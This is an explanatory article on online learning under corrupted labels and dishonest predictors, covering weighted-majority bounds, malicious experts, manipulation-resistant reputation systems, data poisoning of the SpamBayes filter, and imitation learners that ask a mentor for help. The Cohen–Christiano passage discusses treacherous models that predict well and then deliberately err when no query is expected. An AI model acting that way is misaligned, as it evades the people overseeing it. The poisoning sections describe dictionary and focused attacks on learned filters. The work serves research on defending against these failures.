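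For a fixed η and a large enough pool, Binomial Weighting is within one mistake of the best possible deterministic method, and for nearly all pool sizes it is exactly optimal. The proof uses a strategy from Ulam's guessing game, in which one player may lie a fixed number of times when answering yes-or-no questions. The adversary arranges the predictors' advice so that the remaining copies divide equally between the two answers. Whatever the learner predicts, its mistake removes exactly half of them, which is the least that a majority vote can remove. To keep the halves equal, the proof requires a pool of the order of 2^(2^η) predictors, which is 256 for three anomalies but more than four billion for five.

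For small pools, the weighted majority bound can overstate the algorithm's mistakes. With three predictors, Binomial Weighting makes at most 2η + 1 mistakes, which is the best possible. For η = 1,000 that is 2,001 mistakes, while the weighted majority bound is about 2,070 even with the most favourable β. Yet Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that weighted majority also makes at most 2η + 1 mistakes with three predictors if β is above 0 and below 1/2. The β that minimises the bound is close to 1, a penalty so mild that two poor predictors can outvote the good one for longer than necessary. For a very small pool, a firmer penalty (a smaller β) is therefore safer than the bound suggests.

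### Repairing a learner that works only on clean labels

Some learning programs have a low mistake bound on clean data but no bound once a label is false. For example, a program for a place where the weather never changes might predict "dry" on the first day and then repeat the first recorded label forever. On clean data it makes at most one mistake. But if the place is always dry and the first record falsely shows rain, the program is wrong on every later day.

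Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues repair such programs by giving different feedback to different copies. Their conversion strategy needs a deterministic program that changes its state only after its own mistakes and makes at most c mistakes on any clean sequence, even if some of the examples are left out. The learner chooses two penalty factors, α for rejecting a label and β for accepting one, with α + β below 1.

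1. Start with one copy of the program and give it a weight of 1.
2. On each trial, collect the copies' predictions and follow the side with more weight.
3. If the prediction matches the recorded label, change nothing.
4. If it does not, keep every copy that predicted the recorded label as it is. Replace every other copy with two new ones. One treats the label as false, stays in its old state and has its weight multiplied by α. The other treats the label as true, learns from it and has its weight multiplied by β.

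In the example, let both factors be 0.147. The original copy predicts "dry" on the first day, and the false record splits it into a copy that still predicts "dry" and a copy that will always predict "rain". Both have a weight of 0.147. Suppose the learner breaks the second day's tie by predicting rain. The record shows a dry day, so the "rain" copy splits into two copies that each weigh about 0.022, while the "dry" copy keeps its weight of 0.147. From the third day on, the learner is always right.

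The mistake bound follows from the usual comparison of weights. After each of the learner's mistakes, at least half of the total weight splits, and its two parts add up to α + β times what it was. At most (1 + α + β)/2 of the total therefore remains. Now follow the copies that made the right choice at every split, rejecting each false label and accepting each true one. At the end there is one such copy, and it has learned only from clean examples, so it has accepted at most c labels. If r examples are corrupted, it has rejected at most r. Its weight is at least α^r β^c, which gives

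M ≤ (r log(1/α) + c log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + α + β)).

When both factors are 0.147, this is 4.4035(r + c). The learner does not need to know r or c, and the result also covers examples whose instances are corrupted.

A learner that knows both limits can use binomial weights instead. At each of the learner's mistakes, the copy that always chooses correctly has predicted the recorded label, rejected it or accepted it. The bound on the learner's mistakes is the largest q for which 2^q is no greater than the number of sequences of q such outcomes with at most r rejections and c acceptances. With at most 20 corrupted examples (r = 20) and a program that makes at most ten mistakes on clean data (c = 10), the bound is 118, compared with 132 for the fixed factors.

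If the learner can list the functions, voting over them directly gives a smaller mistake bound than the conversion strategy. For the earlier pool of 1,024 functions, with ten mistakes on clean data and 20 anomalies, Binomial Weighting makes at most 65 mistakes. The conversion strategy is useful when there are too many functions to list but an efficient program can learn them from clean labels.

Its own running time depends on how many copies it creates. With binomial weights, the number after M mistakes is at most

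C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, min(r, c)).

With two corrupted examples and c = 10, the learner makes at most 38 mistakes and needs at most 742 copies. With 20 corrupted examples, it could need up to about 100 trillion copies. The method is therefore practical only if there are few corrupted examples or the program itself makes few mistakes.

### Infinite classes of functions

For an infinite class of functions, log n is infinite, so the bounds for finite pools don't limit the number of mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is a better measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is defined using binary trees with an instance at every branching point, where the answer 0 leads left and the answer 1 leads right. The Littlestone dimension of a class, written d, is the largest depth of a full tree in which each path from top to bottom matches the answers of some function in the class. It equals opt(F,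 0), the best deterministic mistake bound on clean labels. It is at most log2 n for a finite class, and it can be small even for an infinite one. For example, if exactly three senders out of an unlimited number are spammers, there are infinitely many possible rules, but the class has a Littlestone dimension of 3. A learner that trusts every sender until a label shows otherwise makes at most three mistakes.

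Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes on any class with finite dimension d. It keeps the functions that fit all labels so far, splits them by the label they give the current instance, and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. Each mistake leaves a group with a smaller dimension than the whole set had. If the dimensions were equal, both groups would contain trees of that depth, and joining these trees under the current instance would give a tree deeper than the set's dimension allows.

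The Standard Optimal Algorithm discards functions permanently, so a false label can make it lose the correct one. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) address this by building a pool of simulated runs. For a sequence of T trials, the pool has one predictor for each set of at most d trial numbers. Each predictor runs the algorithm and assumes that the algorithm errs on exactly the trials in that set. It reverses the algorithm's answer on those trials, keeps the answer on all others, and updates the simulation as though its own prediction were the label.

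For any function in the class, one of these predictors gives the same answer as the function on every trial. That predictor's set contains the trials on which the algorithm would have made mistakes if the function had supplied the labels. The predictors never use the recorded labels, so false labels can change their weights but not their predictions.

A finite pool of C(T, 0) + … + C(T, d) predictors can thus stand in for an infinite class. With N predictors in this pool, the randomized vote has an expected regret of at most

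√((T ln N)/2).

For the rule about three spammers and 1,000 messages, the pool has about 167 million predictors and the regret is at most 97 mistakes. For 100,000 messages, the regret is at most 1,280 mistakes, or 1.3 per cent of the trials. Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound for when the best function makes at most m mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is then at most m + √(2mD) + D, where D is the smaller of d ln T and the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This bound is lower than the first when m is small.

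The regret bound for arbitrary labels grows roughly as √(dT ln T), while no learner can guarantee less than a constant times √(dT). In 2021, Noga Alon and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor for yes-or-no labels. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) removes it for any number of possible labels, even infinitely many.

With more than two labels, a predictor cannot just reverse an answer, because several other answers are possible. Ashkezari and Ben-David start from a pool that has one copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each set of at most d trials. Each copy learns from the recorded labels on its own set of trials and ignores the rest. For any function in the class, some copy learns only from labels that agree with that function, and makes at most d more mistakes than the function does. As in the conversion strategy, one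 copy receives clean feedback even though nobody knows in advance which labels are false.

The same construction can repair other programs. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) attributes the underlying method to Steve Hanneke and colleagues and extends it to any deterministic program that changes only after mistakes. If the program makes at most c mistakes on clean data, its expected regret over T trials is at most √(Tc ln(eT/c)). For c = 10 and T = 10,000, that is 889. Adding 20 false labels brings the bound on expected mistakes to 909, much worse than the conversion strategy's bound of 132. With 2,000 false labels, the total is 2,889, while the conversion strategy's bound is 8,851. The conversion strategy therefore gives the better guarantee only when false labels are rare.

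Computation remains the obstacle, because there may be millions of simulated runs and each must repeatedly compute the Littlestone dimension of what is left of the class. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that instead query whether any function in the class fits a given set of labelled examples, and relates the number of queries to combinatorial measures of the class.

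Under random label noise, Ben-David and colleagues prove a stronger result about true mistakes. Suppose the true function is in a pool of n, chance flips each label with probability p below one half, and the randomized learner updates on every trial. Divide the pool's total weight by the true function's weight. This ratio starts at n and never falls below 1. Let F be the share of weight on predictors that disagree with the true function, which is also the learner's chance of a true mistake. Relative to the true function, a false label multiplies the weight of these predictors by 1/β and a true label multiplies it by β. The average factor is

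p/β + (1 − p)β.

It is smallest at β = √(p/(1 − p)), where it equals s = 2√(p(1 − p)). The ratio then falls on average to 1 − (1 − s)F of its previous value, so its natural logarithm falls by at least (1 − s)F on average. The logarithm starts at ln n and cannot go below 0. The expected number of true mistakes over the whole run is therefore at most

(ln n) / (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))).

If 20 per cent of labels are false, the best β is 1/2 and the bound is 5 ln n, or about 35 true mistakes for 1,024 functions, regardless of the number of trials. If 40 per cent are false, the bound for the same number of functions is about 343. For an infinite class, the number of simulated runs replaces n. With the three spammers, 100,000 messages and 20 per cent noise, the learner makes at most 164 true mistakes on average, although about 20,000 of the labels are false. This bound grows with the logarithm of the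 number of trials, T, and for some classes no learner can avoid that growth. For example, if exactly d instances out of infinitely many have the label "yes", random noise can cause any learner to make a number of true mistakes proportional to d ln T.

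## Handling dishonest predictors

False information can come from the predictors as well as the labels. A film site combines ratings from users, some of whom may have been paid to mislead it, and an attacker may control one sensor in a network. Suppose that every recorded label is true but some of the predictors lie.

### One honest predictor and one liar

In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) study the smallest such pool, with one honest predictor and one liar. The honest predictor is right with probability μ on each trial, independently of everything else. The liar knows μ, the learner's method and the outcome of every trial, and tries to maximize the learner's loss. Both start with equal weights, which the learner updates on every trial. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two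 answers, and its loss is the distance between that average and the label. This loss equals the chance of a mistake under the randomized vote.

Let ρ be the liar's share of the total weight.

| | Honest predictor right (probability μ) | Honest predictor wrong (probability 1 − μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Liar lies | loss ρ, and the liar's share falls | loss 1, share unchanged |
| Liar tells the truth | loss 0, share unchanged | loss 1 − ρ, and the liar's share rises |

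A learner that followed only the honest predictor would lose 1 − μ per trial on average. In the table, a lie adds μρ to this average and a true answer subtracts (1 − μ)ρ. The liar therefore does harm only while it has weight, and it can regain weight only by lowering the learner's average loss.

If the liar lies on every trial and β = 1/2, its share of the total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, dropping each time the honest predictor is right. These shares add up to about 1.26, so constant lying adds at most about 1.26 mistakes on average, however long the run.

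A liar can also fix a more elaborate sequence of lies and truths before the first trial. Etesami and colleagues prove that over N trials the best such sequence does at most 1 + c√(ln N/N) times as much damage as constant lying, where c is a constant. The liar cannot know in advance when the honest predictor will err, so it can't keep the two weights close. One predictor soon gains nearly all the weight by chance, and the number of trials on which both have a substantial share grows at most in proportion to √N. The loss rate therefore tends to 1 − μ.

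Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not robust, because a dishonest predictor with a naive strategy does almost as much harm as one with the best strategy. But their result also limits that harm. The learner's long-run error rate is 1 − μ, the same as the honest predictor's, so the learner would have done no better in the long run if it had known from the start whom to trust.

### A liar who watches the weights

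Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, let the liar decide on each trial after seeing everything that has happened so far. Their liar alternates between two levels of weight. It lies while its share is ρ. Once the honest predictor has been right and the share has dropped to

g(ρ) = 1/(1 + (1/ρ − 1)/β),

it tells the truth until the honest predictor errs and the share returns to ρ.

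On average, each drop in the liar's share adds ρ to the learner's loss, and each recovery subtracts g(ρ). A full cycle gains the liar ρ − g(ρ). The drop takes 1/μ trials on average and the recovery 1/(1 − μ), which makes 1/(μ(1 − μ)) trials per cycle. The long-run loss rate is therefore

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)).

If μ = 0.8, β = 1/2 and the starting weights are equal, then ρ = 1/2 and g(ρ) = 1/3, so the dishonest predictor gains 1/6 per cycle. The loss rate is 0.2 + 0.16/6, or about 22.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the honest predictor alone.

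Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive liar can push the loss rate above 1 − μ², which is 36 per cent here. For β = 1/2 this bound is far higher than any liar can reach. Any strategy that gains in the long run has to balance drops with recoveries, so it can complete at most about μ(1 − μ)N cycles in N trials, and with equal starting weights no cycle gains more than 1/6. The alternating strategy is therefore the liar's best. The loss rate comes close to 1 − μ² only if a cycle gains nearly 1, which requires a β close to 0.

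A fixed vote fares worse, because even a tiny lead in weight lets the liar decide the learner's prediction. The liar lies whenever it leads, and when it is behind, it tells the truth until the honest predictor errs. The learner is wrong on every trial while the liar leads, which is a fraction 1 − μ of all trials, and on a fraction 1 − μ of the remaining trials, so its error rate is exactly 1 − μ² for every β.

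### Whether the algorithm can resist a liar

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "cannot resist" a malicious predictor. The table compares the error rates that an adaptive liar can force at μ = 0.8 with the long-run limits from the general mistake bounds. These limits assume that the honest predictor is the best one.

| β | Weighted average: forced by the liar | Weighted average: general bound | Fixed vote: forced by the liar | Fixed vote: general bound |
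|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 51.2% | 36% | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.7% | 27.7% | 36% | 48.2% |
| 0.9 | 20.4% | 21.1% | 36% | 41.1% |

The liar cannot push the algorithm's mistakes above the general bound because, as *Robust Online Learning* (2026) points out, the bound holds for any set of predictors, including ones that adapt during the run. With a constant β, the bound allows more than one mistake for each mistake of the best predictor, and the liar causes some of those extra mistakes. For the weighted average, the extra loss shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1. It also disappears if the honest predictor is never wrong, because the liar then cannot recover its weight.

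"Cannot resist" is accurate only in a narrow sense. With a constant β, the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of trials, but it is modest. For β = 1/2, it adds about 27 mistakes per thousand trials to the 200 that the honest predictor makes.

Bayraktar and colleagues raise β over time. On trial t they set β = e^(−s) with s = √(8 ln 2/t), which makes β about 0.79 on trial 100 and 0.93 on trial 1,000. Over N trials, the learner's expected loss exceeds the honest predictor's by at most 2√((N ln 2)/2) + 0.3, or 118 when N = 10,000. The learner's loss rate tends to 1 − μ, the lowest possible against a dishonest predictor that can always lie.

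However, their printed update rule multiplies the existing weights by the current β, the version Amir and colleagues found vulnerable, while the regret theorem they cite applies to recomputed weights. The remedy fails here under the printed rule. For example, suppose μ = 0.8 and the liar tells the truth for 6,400 trials, then lies for 3,600. Under the printed rule, the honest predictor's early errors count so heavily that the learner follows the liar almost to the end and loses about 3,600. With recomputed weights, the honest predictor catches up after about 1,600 lies, and the total loss stays below 2,118.

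### False identities

An attacker may register thousands of accounts. If they are all in the pool from the start, they do little harm, because they raise the mistake bound only through its log n term. This holds no matter how closely the accounts coordinate, as long as they can't influence the labels.

Accounts that join later are more dangerous. With β = 1/2, a genuine predictor with ten errors has a weight of 1/1,024, so a newcomer with a weight of 1 outvotes it. An attacker could open a new account for every trial and cause a mistake each time. The learner can prevent this by giving each newcomer a weight of β^M, where M is the number of mistakes the learner has made so far. This treats newcomers as if they had been wrong whenever the learner was. If the total weight includes accounts yet to arrive, at least half of it is on the wrong side at every mistake, so the original proof still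 works with n as the number of accounts ever opened. The drawback is that genuine predictors who join late also start with this lower weight.

The mistake bound is also less useful when no single predictor is good enough to follow. On a recommendation site, each user rates only a few items, and the system has to combine small pieces of information from many people. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise a method for this setting that they introduced in 2007, the influence limiter. It works on the recommendations made to one target user:

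1. As each rating of an item arrives, record how much it changes the prediction for the target.
2. When the target later rates the item, credit each rater whose change reduced the error and debit each rater whose change increased it.
3. On the next item, scale down each rater's influence so that the most damage the rater could do is no more than its accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

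A rater can build up credit with honest ratings and then use it to lie, but its net damage never exceeds c/n. An attacker with n false identities can therefore do at most c damage across all items. This bound holds however few of the raters are honest.

This protection requires the system to ignore some good information from new raters until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami show that the amount lost per genuine rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must lose at least that much in the worst case, up to a constant factor. A system cannot tell an informed newcomer from a random guesser until it has seen enough ratings. It follows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of false identities. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker who submits a rating to distort how the system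 interprets later ones may do damage that the limiter doesn't measure.

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers users who must decide whom to deal with, for example when trading favours. Feedback is noisy, so a user who received nothing cannot tell bad luck from cheating. A central program keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users, starting at 1, and uses an online learning algorithm to decide which pairs to separate and which to reconnect. For every group of users who follow the protocol, the total payoff is nearly what they would have earned by dealing only with each other. With k rounds per user, each additional dishonest user reduces the group's total payoff by at most a constant times k^(2/3), so the limit on the damage grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Christiano also proves that damage of at least a constant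 times √k per dishonest user is unavoidable, because the honest users need that much experience to identify the cheats. The protocol assumes verifiable identities. It limits the harm per account, but another safeguard must limit the number of accounts.

A learner can limit the influence of fake accounts if it knows which users are friends. In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), dishonest users falsify feedback on decisions made for them, while honest users want to do as well as if they had all followed the best single predictor. If each user makes k decisions and a fraction α of users are dishonest, the extra regret per user is roughly √(kα). An attacker can raise α by opening accounts. But if the learner has a graph of friendships, it can replace α with the fraction of honest users' friendships that lead to dishonest users. New accounts barely change this fraction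 unless honest users befriend them.

### How serious each mistake is

Limiting the number of mistakes does not limit how serious they are. A dishonest predictor can be right on a thousand trivial trials and lie on the one that matters. If the stakes are known, the learner can make the penalty proportional to them. The randomized bound then limits total losses instead of mistakes, but it scales with the largest possible loss. With 1,024 predictors, one of them perfect, and β = 1/2, the bound allows losses of up to 13.9 times the largest stake.

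In *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano explains that a learner may take a long time to learn a feature that rarely appears in the data, and then fail on it at the worst moment. He also explains that one mistake counted in a theorem's bound can mean many bad decisions in practice, because the learner improves only when it receives feedback. If people check a random 1 per cent of its decisions, each mistake in the bound corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, so a bound of ten mistakes allows about a thousand.

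Christiano's example is a system that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, an examiner asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the answers are consistent. The examiner then picks one half at random and repeats this until a single number is left to check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, all its answers can be consistent while its answer for the full range is wrong. Each round of checking finds the error with probability 1/8,000, so the system will give the wrong answer about 8,000 times on average before anyone corrects it. Christiano concludes that designers should build systems that can survive a few failures at the worst times, since nobody knows how to control when a learner fails.

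Some failures leave no chance to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that may ask a mentor what to do. They treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding an irreparable error, so the overall chance of success is the product of the payoffs. A small error rate is not enough, because if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent in each of 10,000 rounds, the chance of surviving all of them is about 2 in 10^44. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret to shrink towards zero, whereas the usual guarantee is only that average regret per round does. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general a learner must either keep asking the mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the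 ordinary online sense, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero.

A system can also decline to answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines k generative models, assuming that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a candidate output from it. It accepts the candidate with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. Suppose three of five models are safe and would never produce a certain harmful output, while the other two produce it half the time. With s = 3, the three lowest probabilities are zero, so the algorithm never returns that output. This method needs no labels or record of past errors, but it can fail to answer when the safe models disagree.

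### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator. Each model in the learner's pool gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action. The learner weights the models by Bayes' rule, using only actions the demonstrator chose. It then keeps a top set of every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

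The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act. The learner can therefore take a dangerous action itself only if every model in the top set gives that action a nonzero probability. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w.

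Cohen and colleagues test the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The pool contains 531,441 models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help 487 times on average and no client left. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to

|A| · (24/w + 12)/α³,

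where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. With equal starting weights, it comes to about 2 × 10^50 for the travel agent, which says nothing about a run of 32,768 steps.

Cohen presented the work in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a defence against models that predict well for a time and then deliberately err at a moment they choose. Christiano replied with a hard case in which there are N hypotheses about the demonstrator, one correct and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, exactly one bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest and labels the right action catastrophic. The learner has to ask about all N decisions, because it always sees one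 hypothesis disagreeing with the others and cannot tell whether that hypothesis is the only wrong one or the only correct one.

Weighted majority would do very well here by its usual measure, making at most one mistake in N decisions, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. Safety requires about N queries, whereas the mistake bound grows only with log N, and N may be extremely large if the pool contains every short computer program.

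Cohen agreed that the number of queries could be this large in the worst case, and added that the bound in the paper was even weaker. The paper describes a similar case, in which one model errs at each step, and calls the dependence on w a weakness. But Cohen thought the example far-fetched, because ordinary observations should at first eliminate a large fraction of the wrong models at once, so the true model's weight would grow quickly. Only models able to predict correctly would then remain, and the number of queries would depend on the treacherous models' weight relative to the true model's. Cohen also expected many treacherous models to err at the same especially valuable moments, so that a single query could expose them together. If they spread out their errors, they would cause more queries than the demonstrator would tolerate, but no individual model would gain by erring first.

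Christiano was not persuaded, because if the honest model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, there may be 2^100 treacherous models with at least as much starting weight. A capable treacherous model would also avoid lying when it expected a query, so if such models outnumber the queries people can make, some of them should find a chance to lie when no query is made. Cohen answered that a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to lie, so the honest model should be simpler. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. Neither could settle the question with a proof, and the answer determines whether the method would need too many queries to be practical.

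Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule for deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the dishonest hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε and that the true one has a starting weight of at least δ. The learner follows one side if that side leads by more than ε in weight or if all the hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for the answer. When the lead exceeds ε, the honest hypotheses alone would have chosen the same side, so the dishonest ones have not changed the outcome. Kosoy assumes that a vote of honest hypotheses is safe.

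Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal weight, at most 50 of them dishonest, and the learner follows any majority that leads by more than 50 votes. While many hypotheses remain, each query eliminates nearly half of them, so about ten queries reduce the pool to 50. After that, each query eliminates at least one, so the learner makes at most 59 queries in total. In general, the number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is dishonest, so ε/δ is about N and the learner gains nothing.

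Christiano accepted that this settles how many queries are needed when the demonstrator is deterministic, but thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. The rule also poses a computational problem, because it must run enough hypotheses together to detect when the true one disagrees, while efficient learning programs tend to run one at a time.

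## Using a pool of predictors against a poisoned training set

An attacker can make a predictor unreliable without controlling it, by tampering with its training data. In 2008, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made a popular spam filter useless by controlling 1 per cent of its training messages. Two years later, four members of the group proposed a weighted pool of predictors as one possible defence.

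### Poisoning a spam filter

The filter, SpamBayes, learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. A word that occurs in a fraction s of the spam and a fraction h of the legitimate mail gets a raw score of s/(s + h). SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the words furthest from that value and marks the message as legitimate, spam or "unsure".

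Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked this calculation with messages that contain an entire dictionary. The recipient rightly labels them as spam, so the next retraining raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages, for a score of 0.17. After 101 dictionary messages, it occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.69. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off and sees the spammer's advertisements.

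The experiments used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 e-mails that includes mail from the energy company Enron. The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus 101 attack messages. In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) gives the share of legitimate mail that the filter then misclassified.

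| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (a simulated ideal) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The attacker has to send much more text than the share of messages suggests. When dictionary messages make up 2 per cent of the training set, they contain about seven times as many words as all the original mail.

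A second attack, called the focused attack, blocks one particular message. For example, a company can block a rival's bid by sending spam containing the words it expects in the bid. In Nelson's experiments, when the attacker guessed half of the target's words correctly, 101 such messages made the filter classify the target as spam or unsure more than 90 per cent of the time. Nelson also prints real e-mails that colleagues had received, made up of strings of rare words with no sales pitch. They look like attempts at such attacks, although he saw too few to poison a large commercial filter.

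Every label in these two attacks is correct, because the attack messages are spam. The attacks do harm through programs that learn from the messages, so they would have no effect on a pool of fixed rules.

### The proposal

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, suggest running several classifiers side by side, each designed with different security properties, and weighting their advice by past performance. Nelson's thesis repeats the proposal and names the weighted majority vote as one way to combine the advice. Each round of their game has three steps:

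1. The defender updates the rule that turns the predictors' advice into a single prediction.
2. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over instances and labels.
3. Chance draws an instance and its label from that distribution. The predictors give their advice, the defender's rule combines it, and the defender pays for any error.

The defender tries to keep regret low, and Barreno and colleagues note that in some versions of this game the average regret per round falls towards zero. But in the version they print, the combining rule gives a definite 0 or 1 and the attacker moves second, so an attacker who knows the rule can contradict every prediction. Average regret can approach zero only if the defender randomizes after the attacker's move or can predict a value between 0 and 1.

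They also argue that the attacker must find attacks that succeed against the whole set. With eight filters and β = 1/2, the mistake bound guarantees that the fixed vote makes at most 2.41(m + 3) mistakes, so an attacker who wants to cause 100 mistakes must make every filter err at least 39 times. The attacker can use different tricks against different filters, provided that each filter errs often enough.

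If an attack succeeds anyway, the defender can design a new predictor against it and add it to the pool. Barreno and colleagues do not specify the new predictor's starting weight, which determines how quickly it can correct the pool's predictions. Suppose each of the eight filters has ten recorded errors, so its weight is 1/1,024, and a new attack fools them all. A new filter that resists the attack and starts with the same weight as each of them will outvote all eight after at most four more mistakes.

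But the newcomer must also do well on ordinary mail. If it makes ten more errors on that mail than each of the others before the attack resumes, the pool will make at least 13 mistakes before following it again. Setting a minimum weight, as Littlestone and Warmuth's variant WML does, stops this delay from growing with the length of the pause in the attack.

The defence works only if at least one predictor is unaffected by the poisoning, the labels used to set the weights are trustworthy, and the learner sees enough relevant trials to tell the predictors apart.

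### At least one predictor must escape the poison

Suppose all eight filters learn from the same inbox, and the larger Usenet attack makes each of them block the same 37 per cent of legitimate mail. Over 1,000 messages, half of them legitimate, every filter makes 185 mistakes, and so does the vote, which is within the bound of about 453. The pool has zero regret, but it blocks too much legitimate mail for anyone to want to use it.

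Choosing filters from different suppliers may not help. Nelson points out that BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program's filter, and the learning component of SpamAssassin all use the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes. They differ mainly in how they divide a message into words, so a dictionary attack could affect them all.

The same poison can affect learning methods differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests with false labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With 20 per cent of the training data poisoned, logistic regression lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any poisoning rate tested. A pool containing both would have had a good predictor to follow. However, the attack was indiscriminate, and an attacker who knew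 the pool could look for poison that works on the forest.

Nelson calls predictors "orthogonal" if they are hard to attack as a group, even though each may be vulnerable alone. He suggests giving them different features and learning algorithms, but leaves open how to design such a set. For spam, he recommends combining learned filters with filters based on the sender's network address and with handwritten rules, which a dictionary attack cannot change. Another option is to train each predictor on separate data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) explains that one poisoned label then affects only one predictor.

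Old copies of the filter are an easy source of clean predictors. A defender who retrains every week and keeps each version for a year has a pool of 52, which adds fewer than 14 mistakes to the bound at β = 1/2. Versions from before the attack are free of its poison, but they become less accurate as spam changes.

Keeping many versions also helps when nobody knows exactly when the poisoning began. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a "boiling frog" attack on a program that detects abnormal network traffic. The attacker adds a little useless traffic in the first week and slightly more each week, so the program learns to treat it as normal. When the additions grew by 5 per cent a week, the program missed far more real attacks within a few weeks. A weighted pool of old versions gives the most weight to whichever version makes the fewest recorded errors,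 so nobody has to identify the last clean one.

### The labels that set the weights must be trustworthy

Barreno and colleagues say that the attacker may have arbitrary control of the training data. That control cannot extend to the labels used to score the predictors. In Nelson's account of the game, the defender learns the true labels at the end of each round. The defence therefore needs reliable labels for scoring the predictors, separate from the possibly poisoned examples they learn from.

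Suppose the pool contains a clean filter that is always right and a poisoned filter that, out of 1,000 messages, blocks 185 legitimate ones and gets the rest right. If the attacker falsifies the labels of 93 of those 185, the poisoned filter matches more labels than the clean one, even though more than 90 per cent of all labels are true.

The damage depends on when the learner updates its weights. Suppose the 93 false labels come first, β is 1/2 and the learner follows the clean filter when the weights are equal. A learner that updates on every trial blocks 184 legitimate messages, because too few true labels follow to restore the clean filter's lead. One that updates only after recorded mistakes blocks 93. Amir and colleagues proved that, in their setting, no learner can avoid damage proportional to the amount of corrupted feedback.

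Feedback can also go wrong without an attacker. Nelson and colleagues note that a typical user rarely, if ever, looks in the spam folder. Suppose the system records every message in that folder as spam unless the user moves it back. Once the poisoned filter has the greater weight, the system labels each legitimate message that filter blocks as spam. It counts this as a success for the poisoned filter and an error for the clean one, so the recorded mistakes stay at zero while the user keeps losing mail.

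A training set may still be open to poisoning when another program supplies the labels. Malware detectors often learn from labels that antivirus software provides. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit differences between what the antivirus software recognises and what the detector learns. Existing defences against poisoning gave only limited protection.

A safer method is to have people check a random sample of messages, including some from the spam folder, and to update the weights only on those. If they check one message in ten, they will see about 18 of the 185 disagreements, which is easily enough to identify the better filter. Reliable labels also limit what a lying predictor can do, the problem Bayraktar and colleagues studied.

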